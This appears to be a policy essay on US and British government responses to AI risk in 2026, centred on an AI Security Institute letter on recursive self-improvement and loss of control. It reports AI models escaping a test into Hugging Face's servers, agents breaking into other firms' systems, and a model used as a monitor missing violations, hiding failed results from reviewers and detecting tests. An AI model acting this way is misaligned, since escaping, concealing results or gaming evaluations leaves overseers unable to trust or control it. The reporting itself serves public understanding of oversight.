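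The pages that Trump posted show his signature on the voluntary accord alongside those of the heads or senior executives of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei signed four days after the appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's case against his company, which suggests that the signatures are weak evidence of what the signatories thought. All six companies had business with the government and good reason to indulge the president over a name.

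### The US centre's third name

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name put "innovation" before "standards" and still omitted "safety". When Lutnick announced the previous new name in 2025, he also listed the centre's tasks, so people could argue about what the name meant for its work. This time the centre changed its name because every agency had to follow a rule about one word.

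NIST, the centre's parent agency, complied with the order quickly but incompletely. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) carried the new title by 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the order, but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" directly below that title. California issued a contrary order, and Newsweek reported in December 2026 that compliance was uneven. Congress may undo part of the change, because the House bill to establish the centre in law would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Lawyers need both terms as long as the statute says "artificial intelligence".

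In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute used its partner centre's new name in full and wrote "AI" everywhere else.

Trump's remarks about the danger itself softened during the same weeks. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

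These statements are more consistent than they seem. Trump had come to accept that AI could be dangerous and that the government should do something about it, as long as that was the US government and it kept its lead. Putting the head of the intelligence services in charge literally makes AI risk a security matter. A month before the name change, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) had reported that Washington would press other members of the G20 group of large economies not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Trump's statements in November did not withdraw that request.

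### British ministers talk about control again

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, spoke at the United Nations a few hours after Trump, who had promised to resist attempts to rein in AI. Hughes and Cahill reported in Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help governments agree on common principles and standards for frontier AI. He planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to get an agreement.

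Other leaders used the word "control" too. Before the end of September, several heads of state issued a joint statement called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute that companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI, which then builds even better AI, with little or no human involvement.

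In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers, an accident that led to pressure in Parliament. In a letter of 4 September, which UK Parliament published, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister whether companies had to report such incidents, how confident the government was in their testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

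In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan compared the present with the time of the early factories (Narayan, 2026). Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. Narayan concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he presented the AI Security Institute as one.

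Narayan used Trump's new phrase in a different tone. He said Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and had to build machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". He called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". "Safer" came before "more secure" in his title. He also brought back social harms, which ministers had removed from the institute's remit in 2025, but he chose different ones. He mentioned intimate images made without consent and children on social media, but not discrimination in jobs and benefits.

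The institute was more cautious than its minister, who was promising laws if necessary. In its paper on best practice, published the same day, it warned that progress had outpaced several of the methods companies use to oversee their systems, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while models were still in development. But it also wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and assured companies that it only wanted to help.

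### The institute's letter of 29 November

Seven weeks later the institute's director and its director of research sent the prime minister a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish it.

Their argument starts from the fact that AI companies now use AI to develop their next models, which appears to be speeding up the work. As AI does more of the research, people have less time to check each model and understand less about how it was made. Existing safety methods were already incomplete. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the letter's warning that nobody has a method for making a model behave reliably as its developers want. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times,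 quotes the conclusion that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's abilities could outrun control. They also gave a reason to act before the uncertainty is gone, warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*).

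Faisal and Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute's evidence came partly from its own tests and partly from the companies.

| Evidence | Finding | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking tasks that AI completes alone | Doubled every eight months at first; every five months or less by February 2026; faster since | The institute's tests |
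| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI | Under 1 percent in February 2026, 26 percent in August | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's use of AI research agents in September | Worth about twice its researchers' pay, not counting shares | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra as a reviewer of transcripts | Missed known safety violations in 19 percent, and in 51 percent when it could see the model's chain of thought | The institute's evaluation |
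| Runs in which Astra suspected a test | 85 percent | The institute's evaluation |

The change in doubling time makes a large difference within two years. Suppose AI can now complete hacking tasks that take a person one hour. If that length doubles every eight months, AI will manage eight-hour tasks in two years. If it doubles every five months, AI will manage tasks of about 28 hours, more than half a working week. A defender who planned for the slower rate would be prepared for tasks less than a third as long as those AI could complete.

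The figures for Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, are the most relevant to control. When AI does much of the research, people cannot read everything it produces, so companies will want other AI systems to check it. In the institute's evaluation, Astra missed about one in five known violations. It did much worse when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning of the model it was checking, perhaps because this contained plausible excuses. Astra also hid failed results from reviewers. In most runs it suspected it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use might be worse.

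On the day Burnham published the letter, the AI Security Institute published a calmer explanation for general readers. Its *Technical primer* points out that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also describes how a fault in one generation of models might pass to later ones without anyone having put it there, because each generation shapes the next more as AI does a greater share of the work.

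### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November, Burnham presented the letter to the House of Commons liaison committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees. Self reported that he told the MPs AI might soon improve itself in ways "that we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control". "Humans must always retain control over AI systems", he said. Peter Kyle had called loss of control catastrophic in February 2025 while explaining an institute's remit as a minister, but Burnham was making it the main subject of British AI policy.

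Burnham's language had changed quickly. When Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked him in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from the British institute, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* connects the exchange with a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. By the end of November, Burnham no longer recast such warnings as national security risks.

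He asked other governments to agree on four guardrails, which he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them. First, AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Fourth, AI should be a force for good and be kept away from "bad actors".

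A company could start doing three of these next month. The guardrail on human control is different, because the institute had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to guarantee such control. If governments took this guardrail literally, they would have to stop developers from building more capable models until someone found a method. Burnham did not propose that, and his government had refused in September to support a ban on superintelligence. He told the committee that it was "not all doom". He holds that control is essential and that development can continue without a reliable way to secure it, but he has not yet said what happens if the two conflict.

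Burnham did back his words with some funding and a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of this will go to the institute, but a fifth of it, £100 million, would fund the institute for more than a year and a half at the planned £60 million a year.

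The compact faces difficulties abroad. The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, under an American presidency that opposes new oversight bodies. Burnham will not host his summit until November 2027, and he admitted that the world could not wait that long. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes Britain's presidency as a chance to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

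### Why loss of control came back

Ministers said they were speaking about control again because AI had advanced, their own institute had warned them, and people inside AI companies were raising the alarm.

The advance of AI best explains the timing. When Britain renamed its institute, loss of control was still a laboratory subject. By November 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, and AI led a quarter of the research at one leading developer. A cyberattack had also just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the hackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that November than in the previous six months combined. A criminal who uses AI has not lost control of it, so the attack on the ministry was a case of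 misuse, but it made MPs more willing to believe an institute that had been measuring the same abilities.

Progress in AI alone cannot explain the change in language, however, because American officials faced the same models and mostly had access to them earlier. The president changed the name of the technology and accepted "guardrails" but, unlike Burnham, did not speak about machines that improve themselves beyond human understanding.

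That contrast suggests that the institute made a difference. Its staff could evaluate Astra as a supervisor of other AI because ministers had never narrowed their work to hackers and terrorists, as Kyle had made clear in his letter to Parliament after the renaming. The institute also had enough standing to write to the prime minister and have him quote it the next day. Burnham would have heard about self-improvement anyway, because he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the Saturday before, but the institute added a judgement from people who do not sell AI. Still, it had existed since 2023, so its survival does not explain why a prime minister took up the subject in the autumn of 2026 rather than a year earlier.

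The warnings from inside the industry clearly mattered to Narayan, who told his audience that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees". In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. These employees have seen unreleased models, and some were arguing against their employers' short-term interests.

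The companies' predictions are easier to doubt. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats an intelligence explosion as one of the promises that sustain the AI boom, and notes that Anthropic was about to list its shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He is particularly wary of a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year, and that AI assistance accounted for 80 percent of the extra year's progress. Anthropic blacked out the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

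Salvaggio is right that a company can profit from sounding dangerous, and two of the figures in the table above come from companies. But his objection does not apply to the institute's measurements, or to the break-ins, which embarrassed the companies concerned. Interest in self-improvement also extends beyond people with a financial stake. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, now has a project on it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell ordinary AI development from the kind that calls for stronger safeguards. Jackson is director for AI security research, so at least some specialists now regard the question as part of security.

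Campaigners may also have helped. ControlAI had been telling MPs about extinction for two years, and some of those MPs could press the government from the back benches. But Burnham's office rejected the group's bill in September, and in his statement of 30 November he named the institute and the company heads as the people he had listened to.

On this evidence, AI progress was the main cause, partly because it also produced the other two. Employees spoke out about what they were seeing, and the institute wrote because its results had changed. The institute's survival determined whether a government would hear the warning from its own scientists and repeat it in public. The American centre has tested many of the same models, but the administration has stopped most of the centre's public reports. Its staff may have sent the White House a similar letter, but none has been published.
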